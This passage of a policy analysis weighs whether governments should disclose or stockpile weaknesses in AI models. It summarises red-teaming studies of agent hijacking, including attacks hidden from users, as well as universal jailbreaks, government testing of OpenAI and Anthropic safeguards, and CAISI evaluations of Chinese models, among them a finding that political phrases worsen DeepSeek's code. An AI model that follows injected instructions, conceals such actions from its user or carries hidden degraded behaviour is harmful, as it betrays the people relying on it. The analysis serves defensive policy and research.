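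Most people can't do seven hours of expert work on a jailbreak, but an intelligence service can assign it to one employee for a day. Disclosing a jailbreak therefore protects the public mainly from less skilled attackers, while the NSA and its foreign counterparts can probably find another one. Disclosure achieves less than it would for a software flaw, but the NSA also loses less by disclosing.

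### Who can install the fix

A fix for a hosted model may be incomplete, but the developer can apply it for every user at once. This is a large advantage over Windows, where Microsoft depends on thousands of hospitals and companies to install each patch.

Developers lose this advantage with open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute says that jailbreaks of these models can't be patched, because the developer no longer hosts the weights. Anyone with a copy can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any filter that came with it. The summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones.

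A new version does little to stop jailbreaks, because attackers will keep the old copy. It helps more against hijacking, because the people who run the agents will want the safer version or at least a warning. If the NSA told Z.ai about a way to hijack agents built on GLM-5.2, many of the model's users could protect themselves, whereas telling the company about a jailbreak would mainly benefit its next model.

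### How often do two people find the same software flaw?

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery, and their results differ by a factor of two or more.

For the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used records of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, kept by a private group that finds flaws and writes exploits for them. The 6.9-year average life cited earlier comes from this study, but a quarter of the exploits lasted about a year and a half or less, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

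Ablon and Bogart measured rediscovery as the share of the group's secret flaws that outsiders found and made public within a given period. The median share was 5.76 percent for a year and 0.87 percent for 90 days. When they treated all 14 years as one period, the share was 40 percent.

They found no characteristic that reliably predicted how long a flaw would stay secret. However, flaws the group had bought from outsiders stayed secret for only 1.4 years on average. This is awkward for the VEP, which exempts flaws bought under a non-disclosure agreement, because those may be the ones that stay secret for the shortest time.

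Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found higher rates in *Taking Stock*. Using records from three open-source projects and Google's Android phone software, they counted how often two separate parties reported the same serious flaw before a patch came out. The paper's first version, from July, covered more than 4,300 flaws and put the yearly rate at 15 to 20 percent, according to the security news site Naked Security.

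They had relied on labels in the bug tracker for Google's Chrome browser, and some of the reports marked as duplicates came from a single person or from Google's automatic testing. In October they published a corrected version based on 2,679 flaws, with an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for the Firefox browser and 21.9 percent for Android. It was 3.5 percent for the encryption software OpenSSL, but that sample had only 57 flaws, and OpenSSL's records credited only one of the two finders of Heartbleed.

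The correction also removed an estimate that Herr and colleagues had published in July, that rediscovery of flaws the US government was keeping secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. In the revised version, they say that too little is known about these flaws to support strong claims.

Much of the remaining gap between the studies comes from counting different events. Ablon and Bogart checked whether the public had learned of flaws that professionals had chosen for use in operations. Herr and colleagues looked at any serious flaw and checked whether two people had reported it. People who report flaws to vendors may search the same places with the same tools, while exploit developers may search elsewhere with other methods.

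Both studies probably missed some rediscoveries. Herr and colleagues could not count people who found a flaw after its patch came out, since they had little reason to report it. Ablon and Bogart could not see flaws that other groups had found and kept secret. Ablon and Bogart's sample is closer to what an intelligence agency might hold, but neither study could observe a rival secretly finding the same flaw, which is what such an agency has most reason to fear.

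### From a yearly rate to a five-year risk

The risk of rediscovery builds up over the years, as does the risk of a leak. If others have a probability *r* of finding a flaw each year, the chance that no one else has found it after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. After five years, that chance is about 75 percent (0.943^5) if *r* is 5.7 percent, and about 33 percent if *r* is 20 percent.

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Where the rate comes from | Exclusive after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
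|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart | 94% | 75% | 56% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, corrected overall rate | 87% | 51% | 26% |
| 20% | Top of the original range, close to the corrected Android rate | 80% | 33% | 11% |

The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and for every flaw, and that rediscovery is the only way to lose exclusivity. The Android figures don't fit a constant risk. Outsiders rediscovered 13.9 percent of the flaws within a month and 21.9 percent within a year, whereas a constant yearly rate of 21.9 percent would mean only about 2 percent in the first month. A flaw that no one rediscovers in its first few months may therefore carry less risk afterward than the formula predicts. But later rediscoveries are harder to observe, because by then many of the flaws have patches.

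Ablon and Bogart's own figures are hard to reconcile with 75 percent. If exploits lasted 6.9 years on average and the risk were constant, about 13.5 percent would lose their secrecy each year and only 48 percent would last five years. The difference may be partly because 5.76 percent is a median and the rate was much higher in some periods. Exploits can also lose their secrecy when the people who found the flaw publish it themselves.

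Leaks also make a flaw less likely to stay exclusive. A flaw with a 5.7 percent yearly chance of rediscovery has a 75 percent chance of staying exclusive for five years, roughly as long as the NSA kept EternalBlue. Adding a separate, hypothetical 5 percent yearly chance of a leak lowers that to 58 percent.

### AI has sped up the search

Both studies predate the AI tools that now find software flaws in large numbers. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for zero-days in Google's and other companies' products. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. She says AI has also made it more likely that several people, including attackers, will find the same flaw.

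AI-discovered flaws may also be more dangerous. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's analysis found them more likely to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, as EternalBlue did.

Project Zero is shortening its deadlines in response. Since 2021 it had given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 days to install the patch before it published the details. In November 2026 it dropped the extra 30 days. Attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so Silvanovich thought the delay gave users a false sense of secrecy.

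Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 90 days to patch a flaw. This limit will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. When the time runs out, the team publishes the details even if the vendor has no patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, the team publishes after seven days. It has granted only five exceptions in 12 years.

The VEP looks slow next to these limits. In the contested case worked out earlier, the government told the vendor about the flaw 81 days after the agency submitted it. If Project Zero had reported the flaw to the vendor on the day of the submission, the 60-day limit would have expired during the appeal, and a 30-day limit would have expired before the board voted.

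A shorter deadline shows that experienced researchers expect more rediscovery, but not how much more. If AI raised the rediscovery rate to a hypothetical 50 percent a year, only about 3 percent of flaws would still be unknown to others after five years.

The increase is unlikely to affect all flaws equally. Herr and colleagues point out that malicious groups are more likely to use a tool that is widely available. If the NSA searches Microsoft's products with Mythos and Microsoft uses the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws. A flaw that takes unusual human insight to find may stay secret longer. And if software has enough flaws, as Schneier suspected, even two similar tools could find mostly different ones.

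Faster analysis of patches also makes disclosure riskier. Anyone who installs a patch a month late now spends most of that month exposed to attackers who have studied the patch. The case for disclosure is still strong, since attackers may find an unpatched flaw anyway, but that case now depends more on how fast users update.

### When one attack works on many models

No published study appears to have measured how often two parties independently find the same AI weakness. The evidence is better on transfer, in which an attack built on one model also works on others. If an attack works on a dozen AI models, somebody studying any one of them could discover it. An exploit for Windows file sharing, by contrast, does not work on an Apple computer that runs different code.

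*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, a three-week public competition in which 464 participants tried to hijack agents through the emails, web pages and files the agents were reading. In most scenarios a hijack counted only if the agent also hid it from its user. The participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

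The researchers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on other weak models 25 to 64 percent of the time but never on Opus 4.5. Attacks therefore transferred mostly from well-defended models to weaker ones.

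These rates may be too high. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to the next, so some of the attacks had in effect been developed on several models. Participants also knew more about each agent's task than a real attacker would. And developers have since released newer models. The researchers added one of these, Gemini 3 Pro, to the replay, and 16 percent of the attacks worked on it, compared with 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

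Dziemian and colleagues also identified five groups of nearly identical attacks from the competition that worked across several models and tasks. The largest worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. In four of the groups, all the attacks came from a single participant out of 464 motivated people, while nine people contributed to the fifth. That is some evidence that a powerful attack can stay exclusive to its finder for a while, but the competition lasted only three weeks, and some of the nine may have drawn on techniques they already knew.

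Other kinds of attack transfer less well. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested attacks that software had tuned to one small model in Alibaba's Qwen family. Attacks tuned to a single task worked 61.3 percent of the time on that model, 24.7 percent on a larger Qwen model and 1.9 percent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks tuned to many tasks transferred somewhat better, working 36 percent of the time on the larger Qwen model and 7.7 percent on Gemini.

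*CounterSteer* (2026), which presents a new defence, also found limited transfer. Attacks developed against other models worked only 7 percent of the time on a new one, although this rose to 25 percent when the researchers removed the protective wording from the new model's instructions. Attacks designed to evade detection software worked about 0.4 percent of the time. With the new defence in place, the kind of attack that transferred best failed in all 2,052 trials. But these trials replayed old attacks, and Nasr and colleagues found that a defence can pass such a test and still fail against attackers who adapt to it.

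The results are compatible if the attacks exploit different weaknesses. An attack that exploits how models generally follow instructions can work on many of them, while one tuned to a single model's quirks or filters often fails on others.

The attacks most useful to an agency studying a rival's model are often the most dangerous to keep secret. An attack strong enough to beat a well-defended Chinese model will probably work on some American models too, so keeping it secret leaves Americans exposed. An attack that relies on flaws specific to the Chinese model puts fewer Americans at risk, unless American companies have built products on that model, but such an attack may stop working when the developer releases a new version.

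### What keeps a weakness exclusive

Others are less likely to find a weakness in a model if its weights are secret. If a foreign army trains a classifier on its own images and runs it only on its own equipment, an agency that obtains a copy can study it in private, while most other outsiders can't study it at all. This advantage lasts until someone else steals a copy or recovers one from a crashed drone. A backdoor with a secret trigger can be even harder for others to find, because they are unlikely to hit on the trigger by chance.

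Shared origins have the opposite effect. Many developers train on similar public data with similar methods, so their models can have similar weaknesses. Companies that build on the same open-weight model may also inherit its weaknesses, unless further training removes them. Anyone can download that model and look for those weaknesses. The strong transfer within the Qwen family suggests that a weakness in one base model could spread widely.

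The need for computing power seems to offer little protection, unlike in Hayden's NOBUS example. Nasr and colleagues point out that a defence that a cluster of processors can defeat in a day is far weaker than good encryption. The British testers needed hours, and any serious intelligence service could match that.

How long an agency needs exclusivity also differs. A hosted chatbot may have a successor within months, so an agency may not need five years of secrecy. Even at a yearly rediscovery rate of 20 percent, a weakness has an 89 percent chance of staying exclusive for six months. A military classifier might remain in service for years, so the longer forecast would matter there.

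### Weighing a weak fix against a short secret

The case for disclosing a weakness is weaker when it is hard to patch, because telling the developer may reduce attacks only a little and may do nothing for copies that people have already downloaded. If others find the weakness quickly, the agency has less reason to keep it secret, because it will soon lose its exclusive knowledge while domestic users remain exposed.

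For some weaknesses, these considerations support the same decision. If a weakness exists only in a rival army's private classifier, disclosure would protect no American and few others could find it, so the board would have good reason to keep it secret. If a hijacking attack works on several hosted American models and their developers can block most attempts with a filter, the board should probably disclose it, because the fix would reach every user at once and others may well find the same attack.

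It is harder to decide whether to disclose an attack that works on many models but has no good fix, because disclosure may not stop it and keeping it secret may not work for long. Lohn and Hoffman think that governments and researchers should put more effort into protections other than patches, and that this would justify disclosing weaknesses that nobody can fix. The charter lets the government give protective advice without revealing the flaw, which would suit such cases. For example, the government could advise companies not to let an agent that reads outside email also send files or make payments. That advice would limit the damage from many hijacking attacks, including ones the government has not found.

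## How do government testers and AI developers share flaws today?

Government testers already tell AI companies about weaknesses in their models, and in one case the company fixed the problem within a business day. They do so under voluntary agreements, apparently without involving the Equities Review Board. Since June 2026 the NSA has also had a formal role in reviewing powerful models before release, under rules that the White House has refused to publish.

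### Voluntary agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda would give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute, together with its British counterpart, "plans to provide feedback" on possible safety improvements. That is a statement of intent, and such memoranda usually aren't legally binding. UK AISI has its own voluntary agreements with both companies.

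Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the American arrangements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see everything a model can do. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

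CAISI also renegotiated the earlier agreements to match new instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan. The announcement doesn't specify what changed, but it describes product improvements as voluntary, so companies apparently don't have to fix the flaws CAISI finds. Meta still hadn't joined in late June, when the White House publicly urged it to submit its models, as Hale reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

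The public learns little about the results. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. In June 2026 the press reported that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings on leading models, and Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI continue. CAISI has since listed an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its website, so it has not stopped publishing altogether.

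### Flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed

The best evidence of what the testing achieves comes from two accounts the companies published on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI's team learn how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version.

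The team found two new security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. At first the testers thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Then they combined the flaws with a hijacking of the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported this to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

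A specialist in ordinary software might have dismissed these flaws as harmless, because they became dangerous only in combination with a weakness in the AI. This is a problem for any process that reviews software flaws and model weaknesses separately. CAISI also reported the flaws much faster than in the contested VEP case worked out earlier, where the vendor heard about the flaw after 59 business days. CAISI's report would probably have qualified for the VEP charter's exception for flaws that an agency finds through research and plans to disclose quickly.

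From May 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by looking for universal jailbreaks of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Its team had far more help than any outside attacker would get. OpenAI supplied prototypes of unreleased safeguards, model versions without some of the usual restrictions, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It let the testers read the reasoning its monitoring models wrote before reaching a verdict. It also switched off some protections so that the team could test others separately.

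UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week, and OpenAI changed its safeguards between rounds. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its rules, or retrained its classifiers, the programs that look for harmful content. By the end, UK AISI judged the safeguards much stronger. Its experts could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many warnings. OpenAI had disabled its system for banning accounts during the tests, and a real attacker would probably have lost his account before finding one.

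Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both organizations' tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. The testers tried several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic gave them models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, the design of its safeguards, and a record of the vulnerabilities it already knew about. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores, so they knew how close each attempt had come to succeeding.

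Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses the testers found. For one universal jailbreak, the company decided that blocking that single attack would leave similar ones open, so it restructured its safeguards to deal with them all. The testers also built software that turned a weaker jailbreak into a universal one. When Anthropic published its account, it was still using that result to improve its defences.

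Both companies chose what to report, and neither said how many weaknesses remained open. But NIST (2025) also described the changes as concrete security improvements from CAISI's work. So the channel works, at least when a civilian body does the testing and the developer wants the results.

### What Executive Order 14409 adds

Section 3 of the June 2026 order that also created Gold Eagle sets up a second channel, in which an intelligence agency has the central role. It covers models that are unusually good at cyber operations and has three parts.

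Officials first had to develop a classified set of tests to measure how well a model can carry out cyber tasks. They also had to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

The order then called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get early access partly so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be before the public does.

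Finally, the order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

The benchmarks measure how well a model can attack other people's computers, not how someone could make the model itself misbehave. A model could score very highly and still resist every jailbreak the NSA tried. But evaluators who have access long enough to run the tests also have time to look for weaknesses in the model, and the Congressional Research Service expects the review could reveal vulnerabilities earlier.

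Under the order, officials are to give their assessments to developers and researchers "as appropriate". In his letter, Senator Budd interprets the order as leaving that decision to the NSA's director, but the text is less clear. The sentence giving the director "such a determination" follows a passage about both the threshold and the sharing, and may refer only to the threshold.

### A framework the public cannot read

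The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August 2026, and talks on the next steps were under way a few days later (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). On 4 August, officials told a handful of technology companies that they would not publish the framework (Semafor, *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). The same day, five senators pressed the administration about its opaque standards for judging a model's risk, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

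In September, more than 25 groups from the left and the right asked the government to publish its framework for reviewing frontier AI models. In their letter, they accepted that the government may need to withhold some details, but argued that it must disclose the framework's standards and structure (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026). The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* gives the best reason for secrecy, which is that a published framework would show adversaries what the reviewers check. But the article also points out that the government could publish who conducts a review and how long it takes without publishing the tests.

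The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all, were exempt from release, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One of the records is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, which the government withheld partly under the exemption for classified information. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

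Outsiders therefore can't tell which models the NSA has designated or what it has told their developers. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, it could interfere with the British testing that led to many of the fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The administration also mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings, according to The Next Web. Yet developers of open-weight models have the most to gain from hearing about a weakness before release, because they can't recall a model afterward.

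The government's actions in June may matter as much as the framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration did not approve a broad release until 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now cooperate under an implicit threat. The think tank is critical of the administration but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

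An alleged jailbreak was enough to get Fable 5 withdrawn, which gives developers a reason to be less open. In 2025, Anthropic gave government testers a list of its own known vulnerabilities. A company might now hesitate to do the same.

### Early access for an agency that also attacks

The NSA can use a new model to search for flaws in foreign software before anyone else has the same tool. It can also study the model for ways to hijack it once foreign companies and officials start using it. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that the order puts an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian one such as NIST, in charge of evaluating commercial products. The firm thought foreign developers might face objections at home if they submitted their models.

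The worry applies even if the agencies act in good faith. The Congressional Research Service describes the 30 days as a chance to probe models for offensive and defensive uses. A presidential memorandum of 5 June tells national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. It also asks the NSA, among others, to help companies protect their data centres and AI technology. The NSA therefore has much the same offensive and defensive jobs with AI models as it has with Windows.

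The White House order attaches conditions to the government's access, covering secrecy, security, insider threats, intellectual property and how the government may use what it receives. The conditions on use matter most for this concern, because confidentiality terms would stop the NSA from passing a company's secrets to a competitor, but only a limit on use could stop it from exploiting a weakness it had found. Ropes & Gray observed in June that the details were still open to negotiation. If the final framework settles them, it does so in secret.

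The VEP charter covers only flaws that the vendor does not know about. If a developer gives the government a list of weaknesses it has documented but not yet fixed, agencies do not have to submit them to the board. Without a separate limit on use, agencies could use those weaknesses without having to justify it.

Testers with deep access also tend to find the weaknesses an intelligence agency would most want to keep secret. OpenAI acknowledged that UK AISI found failures that would have been much harder to find without its special access. Others are less likely to rediscover such a weakness, so it is closer to NOBUS than an ordinary jailbreak is. A weakness in an American chatbot's safeguards has limited value to a spy agency, but a reliable way to hijack AI agents that foreign ministries use would be very valuable.

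There are two reasons to think the NSA would still report most of what it found. The government and American companies use these models heavily, and developers could refuse to cooperate with the agency if they learned it was exploiting their products. The threat of refusal is weaker after June, however, because a company that refuses may face export controls.

Nobody outside the NSA can check its work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that government-funded research centres independent of the developers assess the evaluation standards. These centres would help catch technical errors, but they would not settle the concern about offensive use unless they could also see what the NSA did with the weaknesses it found.

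The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. The theft of the NSA's EternalBlue exploit makes that warning hard to dismiss.

### Does anyone have to tell the developer?

No published American rule appears to require government testers to report every weakness they find in a model to its developer. The obligations in the public documents are much weaker:

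| Arrangement | What the developer provides | What the government provides |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 memoranda | Access before and after release | Feedback, which the institute "plans" to give |
| 2026 CAISI agreements | Access, often with safeguards reduced | Feedback and shared information, with no stated duty to report each flaw |
| Executive Order 14409, section 3 | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Assessments of cyber capability, "as appropriate" |
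| VEP charter | Nothing | Notice of a flaw, if the government decides to disclose it |

The unpublished framework might contain a stronger duty to report. In practice, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) report what they find because that is much of the point of their work. UK AISI says its purpose is to inform governments about AI's risks and help leading developers strengthen their systems. But it is easier for an agency to change a habit than a rule, and the NSA has a different purpose.

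The VEP comes closest to a duty, since it starts from a preference for disclosure. But it would be too slow for a 30-day review. Suppose the NSA found a hijacking method on the first day and submitted it at once, but wanted to keep it secret, and another agency objected. Even in the faster version of the earlier example, where the board met promptly and nobody appealed, the vendor heard after 35 calendar days, when the trusted partners could already have the model.

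The government could avoid this by promising to report within a few days any weakness it finds through a developer's voluntary access, and using the VEP only for weaknesses it discovers by other means. The NSA would lose some opportunities, but only those that depended on the developer's voluntary access.

### Reporting without the government

Independent researchers, customers and rival companies also find weaknesses, but they have fewer established ways to report them. Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent, or about 95 companies, had no disclosure policy. Someone who found a serious flaw at one of those companies would have to guess whom to tell.

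A disclosure policy may not be enough. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call jailbreak disclosure broken, and because of the exclusions they found at three leading companies, a researcher who discovers a new jailbreak may be unable to report it through a company's reporting page. The exclusions are partly excusable because jailbreaks are numerous and hard to fix permanently. But UK AISI's work with OpenAI shows that a developer can act on such reports when experts provide details and test the fixes.

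Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of problems and promise not to take legal action against people who act in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

An attack that works on one company's model often works on others too. If a researcher tells only Anthropic about such an attack, Google's customers may remain exposed.

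The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading companies, is an obvious place for developers to exchange warnings, but the public example is modest. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to build a classifier that detects dangerous questions about nuclear technology, and said it would share the approach through the forum. Sharing a defence is easier for a company than telling rivals about a flaw in its own model.

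Government testers could be better placed than anyone to find weaknesses that competing developers' models share, since CAISI examines models from several of these companies and can try an attack on all of them. But the confidentiality terms that reassure each company may keep CAISI from warning the others. If CAISI used OpenAI's internal documents to find an attack that also worked on a Google model, it might not be able to warn Google without revealing something about OpenAI. An agreement made in advance could let CAISI describe the attack to every affected developer while keeping its origin secret.

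## What has the US government published about weaknesses in Chinese models?

Since September 2025, CAISI has published at least six evaluations of Chinese models, which the developers and their customers can read. When it finds a flaw in an American company's model, it usually tells the company privately instead, under a voluntary agreement.

### The first DeepSeek report

On 30 September 2025 CAISI announced its test results for three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: R1, a later version called R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard tests, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

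To test hijacking, CAISI ran agents in a simulated environment and exposed them to malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' login details. The announcement gives only the ratio, so a company deciding whether to use DeepSeek can't tell from it whether the rates were, for example, 1 and 12 percent or 5 and 60 percent.

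R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

CAISI also reported on quality and price. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini, cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance. Unlike vulnerability to hijacking and jailbreaks, a high price is a commercial drawback rather than a security weakness, and including it in the same announcement gave critics an obvious objection.

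### Later evaluations

| Published | Model | Capability, according to CAISI | Weaknesses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best American models | Hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | A modest improvement on V3.1 | Political narratives |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind | None |
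| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Hijacking, jailbreaks, harmful requests |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Well below the latest American models at hacking | Failure to refuse hacking tasks |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | The most cyber-capable open-weight model | Mainly a report on cyber capability |

The December report covered Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American company using it in English would therefore see little of the censorship. CAISI used a larger set of questions than in the first DeepSeek report, so the results aren't directly comparable.

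By May 2026 the finding on price had reversed. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met its criteria for similar ability and price, and found the Chinese model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI estimated the gap at eight months, using tests it had committed to in advance, some of which DeepSeek could not have seen.

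CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined security again, with much better results for the developer. CAISI took 31 publicly available hijacking attacks and chose the most effective one for each model and situation, as a real attacker might. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

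GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious questions about hacking, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. But it did not refuse any of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

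Z.ai itself warned about GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls. The delay seems to have achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past those safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.ai. However, CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own tests on 30 October, which showed GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese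 news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

Over the year, CAISI shifted its focus from how easily Chinese models fail to how well they can hack. Hacking ability is not a defect the developer can patch, though the developer can add safeguards.

### Political words and insecure code

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike found that politically sensitive words in a request can worsen the code that DeepSeek writes. According to FDD (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, DeepSeek normally coded well, and its best model wrote code about as secure as its closest Western competitors did. DeepSeek's performance fell dramatically when prompts contained phrases that the Communist Party considers sensitive, especially ones about repressed minorities.

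CAISI's tests would probably have missed the problem CrowdStrike found, which appears when somebody puts a political phrase into an ordinary task. CAISI measured political bias with political questions and measured ability separately, with ordinary tasks. The problem also endangers people who never use DeepSeek, because a programmer may put the insecure code into a product and sell it.

DeepSeek could have planted the behaviour, and a state that wanted to spy on those minorities might find it useful. But training a model to follow Chinese censorship rules could also unintentionally make it worse at handling any request that mentions a forbidden subject. The insecure code would look the same in both cases, so it is weak evidence of sabotage. The cause hardly matters to a programmer, since the remedy is to check the code or use another model.

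### How fair are the comparisons?

CAISI downloads the weights of Chinese models and runs them on its own servers with the settings the developer recommends. It first checks that it can reproduce some of the developer's published scores. Many American companies would run the models in much the same way. I think this is a reasonable answer to the charge that CAISI's tests unfairly make Chinese models look bad.

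The American models in the GLM-5.2 comparison, however, were hosted products with whatever filters their developers normally add, while GLM-5.2 had only its own trained refusals. The comparison therefore shows customers how safe each option is as supplied, but not which company trained its model better. CAISI cautions that Z.ai's hosted service might perform differently, especially on security and safeguards.

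CAISI also used two versions of the American products. To measure capability, it had their filters switched off so that refusals would not lower the scores. To measure safety, it left the filters on. Each choice makes sense for its own test, but the public can't use the unfiltered versions, so ordinary customers can't buy an American product that is both as capable and as safe as the two results together suggest.

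The choice of American models also has a large effect on the comparison. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a test of exploit development, while top American models that the testers did not name averaged 76.2 percent. In the GLM-5.2 report two weeks earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, had scored 38.1 on the same test. Kimi K3's score was therefore about 85 percent of Opus 4.8's, but only 42 percent of the unnamed models' average. Comparisons between the two reports are rough, because GLM-5.2's own score rose from 21.4 in the first to 24 in the second.

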